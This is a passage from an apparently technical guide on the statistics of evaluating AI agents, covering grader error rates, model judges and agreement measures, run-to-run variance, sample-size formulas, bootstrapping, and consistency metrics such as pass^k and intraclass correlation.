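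One bug in shared grading software can affect a whole benchmark. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a group that overlaps with the Veritas team, audited 267 tasks from several benchmarks and dropped 45 because of confirmed defects. In 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Graders written by language models tend to be too strict, whereas existing graders tend to be too lenient. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write graders for the 222 tasks that remained. Depending on the model, these graders rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup, so its grader rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested its grader but hadn't checked that a correct solution would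 pass. Running the reference solution first is an easy way to catch a grader that rejects everything.

### Reviewing real passes and fails

To estimate how often a grader misjudges a particular agent, people have to review that agent's runs. They should draw one random sample from the passes and another from the fails. The error shares they find differ from a and b because they are fractions of the grader's passes and fails, while a and b are fractions of the runs that actually failed and succeeded. In the 300 runs above, 10 of the 180 passes are wrong (5.6%), although a is 10%, and 30 of the 120 fails are wrong (25%), although b is 15%.

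The reviewers can use their own shares directly. If w is the share of passes that are wrong and v the share of fails that are wrong, then

p = q(1 − w) + (1 − q)v

With the numbers above, 0.60 × 0.944 + 0.40 × 0.25 again gives 0.67. This method avoids dividing by J and doesn't use error rates from another agent, but it needs a reasonably large sample. A manager who reviews 50 passes and finds no mistakes can conclude only that probably fewer than about 6% of the passes are wrong.

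*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) checked only failure verdicts, using 150 public runs from five benchmarks of web and desktop work. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. The paper concludes that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

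| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Fails audited | Good work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Short answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
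| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 |

The causes differ by benchmark. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, and OSWorld's checks missed valid solutions that their designers had not foreseen. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench's five errors came from changes in the web, such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA pages that blocked the agent. WorkArena had no confirmed errors, but with only 24 runs the true rate could be above 10%.

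Only the 16 rejections of good work (10.7% of the fails) are strictly false fails. In the other 7 cases, the agent did not finish because the task was impossible. Calculating the false-fail rate b from the 10.7% also requires the agent's pass rate. If every pass is correct, b is about 20% for an agent that passes 30% of its runs and under 3% for one that passes 80%. Dong and colleagues audited no passes, so their study does not measure false passes.

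Their reviewers also disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the two models and two human groups gave separate estimates ranging from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false fails (good work that was rejected) instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. An audit of a computer-use benchmark that relies on text logs alone will probably miss many false fails.

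### Agreement and the direction of error

Developers often test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The simplest statistic is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match, but a useless judge can still have decent accuracy. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers judged spreadsheets and presentations made by agents against 2,464 criteria. They marked 66.3% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults.

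Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, which is the probability that both graders would pass a run, or both fail it, if each kept its usual pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that always answers "met" scores 0. The bankers agreed with each other on 92.1% of the criteria. That gives a kappa of 0.82, a sensible standard for a judge of this work.

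Kappa doesn't show whether a judge tends to pass bad runs or fail good ones. Suppose two judges each grade 100 runs, 50 good and 50 bad.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs passed | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Bad runs passed | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score reported for the agent | 70% | 30% |

If the shop used X to approve refunds automatically, it would pay out 20 that it should have refused. With Y, it would send 20 correct refunds to a manager unnecessarily, which would be annoying but lose much less money. In training, X would reward the agent for bad work. Dücker and colleagues report F1 on the unmet criteria, which combines the share of faults that a judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real. F1 on the bad runs would be 0.75 for X and 0.83 for Y, so it favours the judge that catches more bad work. But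 F1 is a single number, and applying the correction formula requires both a and b.

The near-miss method works on model judges too. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one model to judge all its tasks, and the judge's instructions allow numerical answers to be off by up to 5%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge answers that were 4% off, it wrongly failed them on 100 of the 500 tasks. It also passed answers that were 6% off on 40 tasks, rejected a correct paraphrase on 47, and changed its verdict on 72 when given the same input twice. Ordinary code should do at least the numerical comparisons.

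### What makes a better judge

A stronger model does not necessarily make a better judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares its own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two older ones on 140 human-labelled web runs. It also tests the older judges with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

| Judge | Model | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Kappa |
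|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

With GPT-5.2, both older judges accepted far less bad work but rejected far more good work, and WebJudge became worse overall. Rosset and colleagues attribute their own judge's advantage to its design, particularly how it selects evidence.

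They estimate that better scoring criteria accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development. Their judge writes the criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run, because a model that writes and scores criteria together tends to fit them to whatever the agent did. The criteria must not add requirements that the user never stated. They must also be independent, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one early mistake. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has run out, the judge must check whether organic ones were available before scoring.

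The judge also scores separately how well the agent worked and whether the user got what she wanted. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login page without a password can earn full marks for process, but it fails on outcome. The judge picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, whereas older judges read all of them at once or only the last few. When the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the judge goes by the screenshots. Finally, it checks whether the agent did anything the user didn't ask for, such as adding a warranty.

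The 1% false-pass rate is probably optimistic, because Rosset and colleagues developed the judge on those same 140 runs and the annotators followed the guidelines that the judge implements. A second set of 106 runs, labelled by outside annotators, is a fairer test. On that set, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57), but its false-pass rate was 8% and its false-fail rate was 31%. At those rates, an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time would score about 45%.

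When the outside annotators saw the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning may have alerted them to real faults they had missed, or it may have persuaded them of faults that weren't there. The study provides no way to separate these effects. Anyone measuring a judge's error rates should record their own verdicts before seeing the judge's.

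### The same judge with different agents

An evaluator who measures a judge's error rates and reuses them for the next version of the agent assumes that the rates stay the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on 35 coding agents that shared a scaffold and differed mostly in the model or its settings. Three judge models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) read the bug report and the patch for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Li compared the judges' verdicts with the results of the hidden tests.

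GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, with a median of 40% across agents. The median for each of the other two judges was about 66%. All three accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents, even on the same tasks. Within tasks, the rank correlation between an agent's solve rate and its rate of wrongly accepted patches averaged 0.82. A natural explanation is that a strong agent's wrong patches look more like right ones, although Li's data show only the association.

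The evidence gave little support to two other explanations. The first is that some of the "failed" patches may have been correct, since OpenAI found faulty tests in this benchmark. A separate model disputed 23% of the test failures that most of the judges had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. The second is that strong agents might write more persuasive closing messages. The judges in the main experiment never saw these messages, and adding them in a randomised experiment changed the false-pass rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

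The judges' errors had a moderate effect on choosing between versions. Li examined 20 pairs of successive versions with each of the three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. In 8 of them, the judge's scores indicated an improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in 3 they missed an improvement that the tests had established. No judge's scores clearly favored a version that the tests showed to be worse. The judges' estimates of the difference between versions were off by an average of 3.8 points.

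The error grew much larger, averaging 19.5 points, when Li corrected the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one. The invented pair of agents above shows how this happens. If we apply the first agent's false-pass rate of 0.05 to the second agent, the formula estimates the second agent's success at 0.63, when the truth is 0.55. The real judges separated good patches from bad ones poorly, with median values of J between 0.19 and 0.38, so the formula multiplied any mismatch in the rates by roughly three to five. These judges saw only the patch, and one that could run the code might do better.

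On τ-bench, one judge confidently picked the wrong agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 9 points on the retail tasks according to the database check, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. One reason was that Claude broke the rule against sending text to the customer in the same message as a tool call about seven times in a typical successful retail conversation. GPT-4o rarely broke it, and Li had asked the judge whether the agent followed the policy. This explains only part of the reversal, since the judge cited the rule in about a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected. The judge was also arguably right about a different question, which was whether the agent followed the policy rather than whether it reached the correct result. A shop that cares only whether the refund arrived should say so in the judge's instructions.

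Li recommends a paired audit, in which evaluators draw a random sample of tasks, determine the true outcome for both versions on each task, and compare the outcomes. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can make the estimate slightly more precise. In Li's simulations with 80 audited coding tasks, these verdicts narrowed the 95% interval for the difference between versions from 14.9 to 14.2 points, so even with them, 80 audited tasks are usually too few to detect a 5-point difference.

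## Repeating runs and putting an interval on the score

Even with a perfect grader, the refund agent's score would probably vary between evaluations. To separate real improvement from chance, evaluators repeat the runs and put a 95% interval around the score. If they repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

### Why identical evaluations disagree

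Most of the variation starts in the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each one at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, but its output can still vary because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. That order can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server handles at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

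The environment adds more variation. A program that runs close to its time limit may pass on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one. Companies that host models can also change the software behind a model's name at any time, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) notes about its own experiments. A model judge can also contradict itself, as the MCP-Atlas judge did.

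Cached replies can also make an agent or a judge look more consistent than it is. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, first asked model judges to score the same answers again, 99.8% of the repeats matched the earlier replies character for character, because the service relaying the requests had returned stored copies. Evaluators should check for caching before concluding that an agent or a judge is consistent.

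### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three openly available models in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym. Each combination ran at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0, giving 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

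The table gives the average score over the ten repetitions and the standard deviation, which measures how far a single repetition's score typically falls from that average. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on coding, not the benchmark with a similar name.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
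| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation is a better measure of noise because the gap tends to grow as runs are added. With ten runs, the gap is typically about three standard deviations.

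Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier in any of the six pairs. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so an evaluator who lowered the temperature to reduce noise would have measured a much worse agent. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature unless the agent will also run at the lower temperature when deployed.

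Bjarnason and colleagues compared the runs' trajectories token by token and found that two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median point of divergence was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and looked in a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check the Django source code" and searched the whole directory. The first run broke the file by putting its new code in the wrong place, and the second solved the task. The example shows how a small difference can grow, but the study didn't test whether early divergences generally cause different outcomes.

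These models are weaker than the current leading ones. Newer agents also vary between runs, although an agent that solves nearly every task has less room to. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, ran eight agents, including Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three times on each task. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds. The first, second and last places stayed the same in all three rounds because the gaps there were too large for this variation to change the order.

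### The variance of an average score

The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks, m times each, and has its own probability of success on each task. Then

Var(score) = σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N m)

The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the success probability p differs from task to task. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and measures how much the agent's results vary when it repeats a task. Repeating runs reduces only the within-task term in the score's variance, whereas adding tasks reduces both terms.

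Agents A and B from the first section are the two extremes. Suppose their results over five runs reflect their true pass probabilities. Agent A always passes three tasks and always fails two, so σ_b² = 0.24 and σ_w² = 0. Agent B passes each task 60% of the time, so σ_b² = 0 and σ_w² = 0.24. More runs on the same tasks make B's score more precise but add no information about A.

Which terms count depends on the question. If the shop wants to know how the agent will handle next month's customers, both terms count, because the test tasks are a sample from a larger population and another sample might have been easier or harder. If the shop only wants to know whether one version does better than another on these particular tasks, the first term drops out, because the choice of tasks is no longer a source of chance.

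DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym gives a sense of the sizes. Its standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies σ_w² ≈ 0.11. With one run per task, the two variances add up to the score times one minus the score, 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23, which leaves about 0.11 for σ_b². The standard error, meaning the standard deviation of the final average, is then as follows:

| Runs per task | On these 500 tasks | For new tasks of the same kind |
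|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 points |

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. After ten runs, that is roughly ±0.9 points for the fixed set and ±3.1 for new tasks, so a published "±" means little unless the paper specifies which interval it reports. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) does this well by stating that its intervals cover repeated runs of a fixed benchmark.

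Evaluators can estimate between-run noise much more precisely from the variance within each task than from the standard deviation of a few overall scores, which is the method many use. The estimated variance for a task is p̂(1 − p̂) × m/(m − 1), where m is the number of runs and p̂ is the share that passed, and these variances are then averaged over tasks. With ten overall scores, the 95% interval for a standard deviation of 1.5 is about 1.0 to 2.7, so most of the differences between the standard deviations in the table above could be chance. In a simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks. Both methods need at least two runs per task.

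### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each run once on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. If one agent is really 2 points better, the worse one will still come out ahead in about 17% of such comparisons.

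To find how many repetitions would settle the matter, an evaluator chooses two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (called power) of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a true difference Δ and a run-to-run standard deviation σ, each agent needs

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

repetitions of the benchmark. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, n is 8.8, so each agent needs 9 repetitions. A 1-point difference would take 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, while a 5-point difference takes only 2. The formula treats σ as known. If the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few overall scores, 9 becomes about 10.

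These numbers are for 500 tasks. On a set of 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 89 repetitions. Both sets need roughly 4,500 runs per agent, because the total number of runs determines the precision when the question is about a fixed set of tasks.

At the extreme, a team may care about only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation across runs of the same pairing was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

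### Comparing agents task by task

The sample-size formula applies only to the fixed set. A developer usually also wants to know whether the new version is better at this kind of task, and then the choice of tasks counts again. Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of this noise, because a hard task tends to pull both scores down and its difficulty cancels in the difference:

Var(difference) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / N

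Here Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the two agents' results across tasks. Their covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, and a larger covariance makes the variance of the difference smaller.

In the first section, the refund agent's score rose from 60% to 66% after an update. Suppose the shop has 200 test tasks and ran each version once:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
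|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 105 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 27 | 53 |

If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the 6-point gain is 4.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from −3.4 to 15.4. The paired calculation uses the 42 tasks on which the versions disagree. Its standard error is 3.2 points, and the interval runs from −0.3 to 12.3. Pairing makes the interval a third narrower without any extra runs, but the shop still can't rule out that the update made no difference.

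Running each task several times would help more when comparing two versions than when estimating a single score. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the effect of the task difficulty they share, but not the random variation between each version's runs. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks, though on one benchmark the choice of tasks added more when the temperature was low. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison can detect between two models scoring near 50% is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

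Pairing works only if both agents face the same task. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes one of her planned experiments in which one system received a modified copy of the code repository and the other the original. She discarded the pairing because the systems would not have been solving the same problem, even though the tasks had the same names.

### Resampling by task, and small samples

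The *bootstrap* estimates an interval by resampling the data. For a paired comparison of two agents on 200 tasks, the evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from that set, allowing repeats, keeps every run of both agents on each drawn task, and recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions of this process, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

The evaluator has to draw whole tasks because runs of the same task resemble each other. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, which gave 495 results per model. Treating these results as independent produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set, because the calculation counted stable differences in difficulty as random variation.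 With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

Tasks can resemble each other too, as when ten concern the same repository or customer account. The evaluator should then resample whole groups of related tasks instead of single tasks. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

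With few tasks, the normal approximation behind "1.96 standard errors" is unreliable. If an agent passes 18 of 20 tasks, the resulting interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it passes all 20, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent can't fail. The Wilson interval, which *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses for its pass rates, stays between 0 and 100%. It gives 70% to 97% for 18 passes and 84% to 100% for 20. It assumes independent results, so it suits one run on each of many tasks or many runs of one task, but not repeated runs on each of many tasks.

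An interval for a small number of paired differences is usually based on Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. In a comparison on five tasks, Jarmak first saw one configuration lead by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, because of one unusually low score on one task. After three repetitions of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035. With five differences, the multiplier is 2.776 instead of 1.96, and the interval ran from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

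The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of small samples either. Jarmak cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which the bootstrap, with fewer than ten runs, produced false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Noise that more tasks cannot remove

When a model judges the results, the formula needs more terms. Some judges are strict with everyone, which does no harm in a comparison if both agents have the same judge. But a judge may also favor one agent over the other, which biases the comparison. This probably explains why GPT-6 Sol chose the wrong agent on τ-bench. Judging ten times as many conversations would have narrowed the interval without correcting the bias.

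Anand makes the argument exact. For N tasks and J judges, with one run and one judgement of each, the error variance that matters in comparing systems is

σ_st² / N + σ_sj² / J + σ_e² / (N J)

The first term covers systems doing better on some tasks than on others, the second covers judges favouring some systems, and the third covers everything else. The second term does not depend on the number of tasks, so with one judge, adding tasks cannot bring the error below σ_sj².

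Anand measured how much this matters by collecting 350,000 judgements of chat answers. For four sets of questions, he calculated reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. With a single judge drawn from six current models, reliability would level off between 0.80 and 0.93 however many questions were added. The limit for MT-Bench, a well-known chat benchmark, was 0.798, just under the conventional standard of 0.8, though this estimate is rough (its 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.87). Reaching 0.8 with 30 MT-Bench questions took five judges. The figures may differ for agent runs, but it follows from the algebra that reliability has a limit on any task scored by a single judge with such preferences.

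Asking judges to compare two answers instead of scoring each one can raise the single-judge limit. When four judges chose the better answer from each pair, they largely agreed about the systems, and the limit rose to 0.986. However, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, so judges have to see every pair in both orders.

Using several judges doesn't have to cost more than using one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates five judges across the answers so that each scores an equal share. In tests on MT-Bench with five judgements per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of resamples, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Rotation can't correct a preference that all five judges share, so the panel's average still needs checking against human judgements or outcomes.

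### Repetition or more tasks

Nine repetitions of 500 tasks for each of two agents come to 9,000 runs, which many teams cannot afford. If the aim is to estimate performance on tasks outside the benchmark, the money is better spent on adding tasks than on repeating them. For a fixed number of runs, the within-task term of the variance formula is the same however the runs are divided, while the between-task term shrinks with every added task. With DeepSWE-preview's variances, 5,000 runs give a standard error of 1.6 points when spread over 500 tasks and 0.7 points when spread over 5,000.

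The benefit of repetition can also be small. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval for new problems by only 14%, because the model always passed or always failed about 80% of the problems. But those models wrote a single answer at a low temperature, and agents seem to vary more. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios and got mixed results on 16. For DeepSWE-preview, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by about 29%.

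The objection is weaker once the cost of a good task is included. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro needed about two hours per task, and writing a new one is unlikely to be faster. If a new task costs c_t and a run costs c_r, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a budget is to run each task

m* = √( (σ_w² / σ_b²) × (c_t / c_r) )

times. If a task costs as much as 100 runs, this gives about ten runs per task for an agent like DeepSWE-preview, whose two variances are nearly equal, and about five for the models in their study. Small departures from the optimum make little difference.

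When the set of tasks is fixed, as on a public benchmark, only repeating runs can make the comparison more precise. Even a team that plans to spend most of its money on tasks needs to run some of them two or three times to estimate each source of noise. Jarmak recommends choosing beforehand the smallest difference that would change the decision. A team that would switch versions only for a 5-point gain can often manage with two repetitions of 500 tasks, and need not pay for the 36 repetitions that detecting a 1-point difference would require.

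## Measuring how consistently an agent succeeds

Repeated runs also show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time, which an average score doesn't show. Agents A and B from the first section both average 60%, but A always passes the same three of its five tasks and always fails the other two, while B passes each task in three out of five runs.

### At least once, or every time

The usual metrics are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where Chen and colleagues used it in 2021 to score models on HumanEval. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five patches and keep one that works, but a service desk has to get every customer's request right, so pass^k suits it better.

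An evaluator who has run each task m times can estimate both from c, the number of those runs that passed:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and it is 0 when k is larger than n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only passes. The formula for pass@k gives 1 minus the share that contain only failures. Agent B's five runs on each task form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two passes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 3/10 and pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 9/10.

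| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Counting pairs gives the right pass^2 on average, although the estimate can be too high or too low for any one task. Squaring B's pass rate is simpler and gives 0.36. That is right if B's true success probability is exactly 0.6, but the evaluator knows only the observed rate. Squaring an observed rate overestimates pass^2 on average, by p(1 − p)/m, or about 0.05 here.

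Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both metrics from ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent is therefore between A and B. It nearly always solves some tasks, never solves many others, and solves a large group only some of the time.

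The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can also point to a problem in the scaffold. Devstral-2 at temperature 0 did much worse in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. In R2E-Gym it solved 35.4% of tasks per run but about 60% at least once in five attempts, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks there, but not reliably.

Both metrics magnify the grader's errors. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 10% of bad runs and wrongly fails 15% of good ones, as in the refund example, and its errors are independent from run to run. An agent that never succeeds would have a measured pass@5 of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An agent that never fails would have a measured pass^5 of 0.85⁵, or 44%. Evaluators who report either metric at a large k therefore need a more accurate grader than those who report only pass@1.

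### Outcome consistency

A low pass^5 could mean that an agent is erratic or simply that it is weak. Outcome consistency removes some of this ambiguity by counting steady failure as consistent. For an agent with success probability p on each task,

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time. If the observed rates are the true ones, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.04.

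Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4(p − p²), and the averages of p and p² over tasks are pass@1 and pass^2,

outcome consistency = 1 − 4(pass@1 − pass^2)

Outcome consistency is easier to interpret as agreement between runs. Two runs of a task agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is twice the average agreement, minus 1. Agent B's 0.04 means that two runs of the same task agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from two coin tosses. A score of 0.5 means that they agree 75% of the time.

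In practice, evaluators replace p with the share of m runs that passed. This makes the score too high by 4p(1 − p)/m on average, because chance differences from p raise the average square. An agent that passes every task half the time should score 0, but it scores about 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. An agent that always gets the same result on a task has no such bias, so using few runs makes erratic agents look steadier without changing the steady ones. If every task had the same number of runs, a simple correction removes the bias:

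corrected score = (m × observed score − 1) / (m − 1)

With five runs, the correction lowers an observed score of 0.60 to 0.50 and the coin-tossing agent's score from 0.20 to 0. Evaluators shouldn't compare uncorrected scores based on different numbers of runs.

An agent that crashes at the start of every run also has an outcome consistency of 1. The score is therefore meaningful only when read alongside pass@1, which shows whether the agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails.

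### Intraclass correlation and the mix of tasks

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a different measure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree. It combines the between-task and within-task variances from the previous section:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The ICC is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for agent A, whose results depend only on the task, and 0 for agent B, whose results depend only on chance.

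However, the ICC also depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose. Suppose an agent passes each of ten tasks 90% of the time. Its pass rate doesn't differ between tasks, so its ICC is 0. If the evaluator adds ten tasks that the agent can never do, its ICC rises to 0.82, although the agent hasn't changed. Outcome consistency also rises, from 0.64 to 0.82, but only because it averages in ten tasks that always have the same result.

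This matters for interpreting the results of Mustahsan and colleagues, who ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times per question on two benchmarks. GAIA asks an assistant to find short factual answers using tools, and its Level 3 contains the 26 hardest questions. FRAMES tests whether a system can combine facts from several documents, and they used 50 of its 824 questions. The within-task variance and the agreement between runs in the table follow from the ICC and between-task variance they report.

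| Questions and model | Accuracy | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 | 91% |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 | 81% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.74 | 87% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.50 | 82% |

On GAIA Level 3, GPT-5's runs agreed with each other less often than GPT-4o's, but its intraclass correlation (ICC) was twice as high, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that it is more consistent as well as more accurate. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed nearly every question, so its results were steady across runs but differed little between questions.

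GPT-5 had a lower ICC than GPT-4o on FRAMES, and the paper describes it as the less stable model. GPT-5's runs did agree less often, but most of the difference in ICC came from its between-task variance, which was half of GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o's between-task variance, GPT-5 would have had an ICC of about 0.66.

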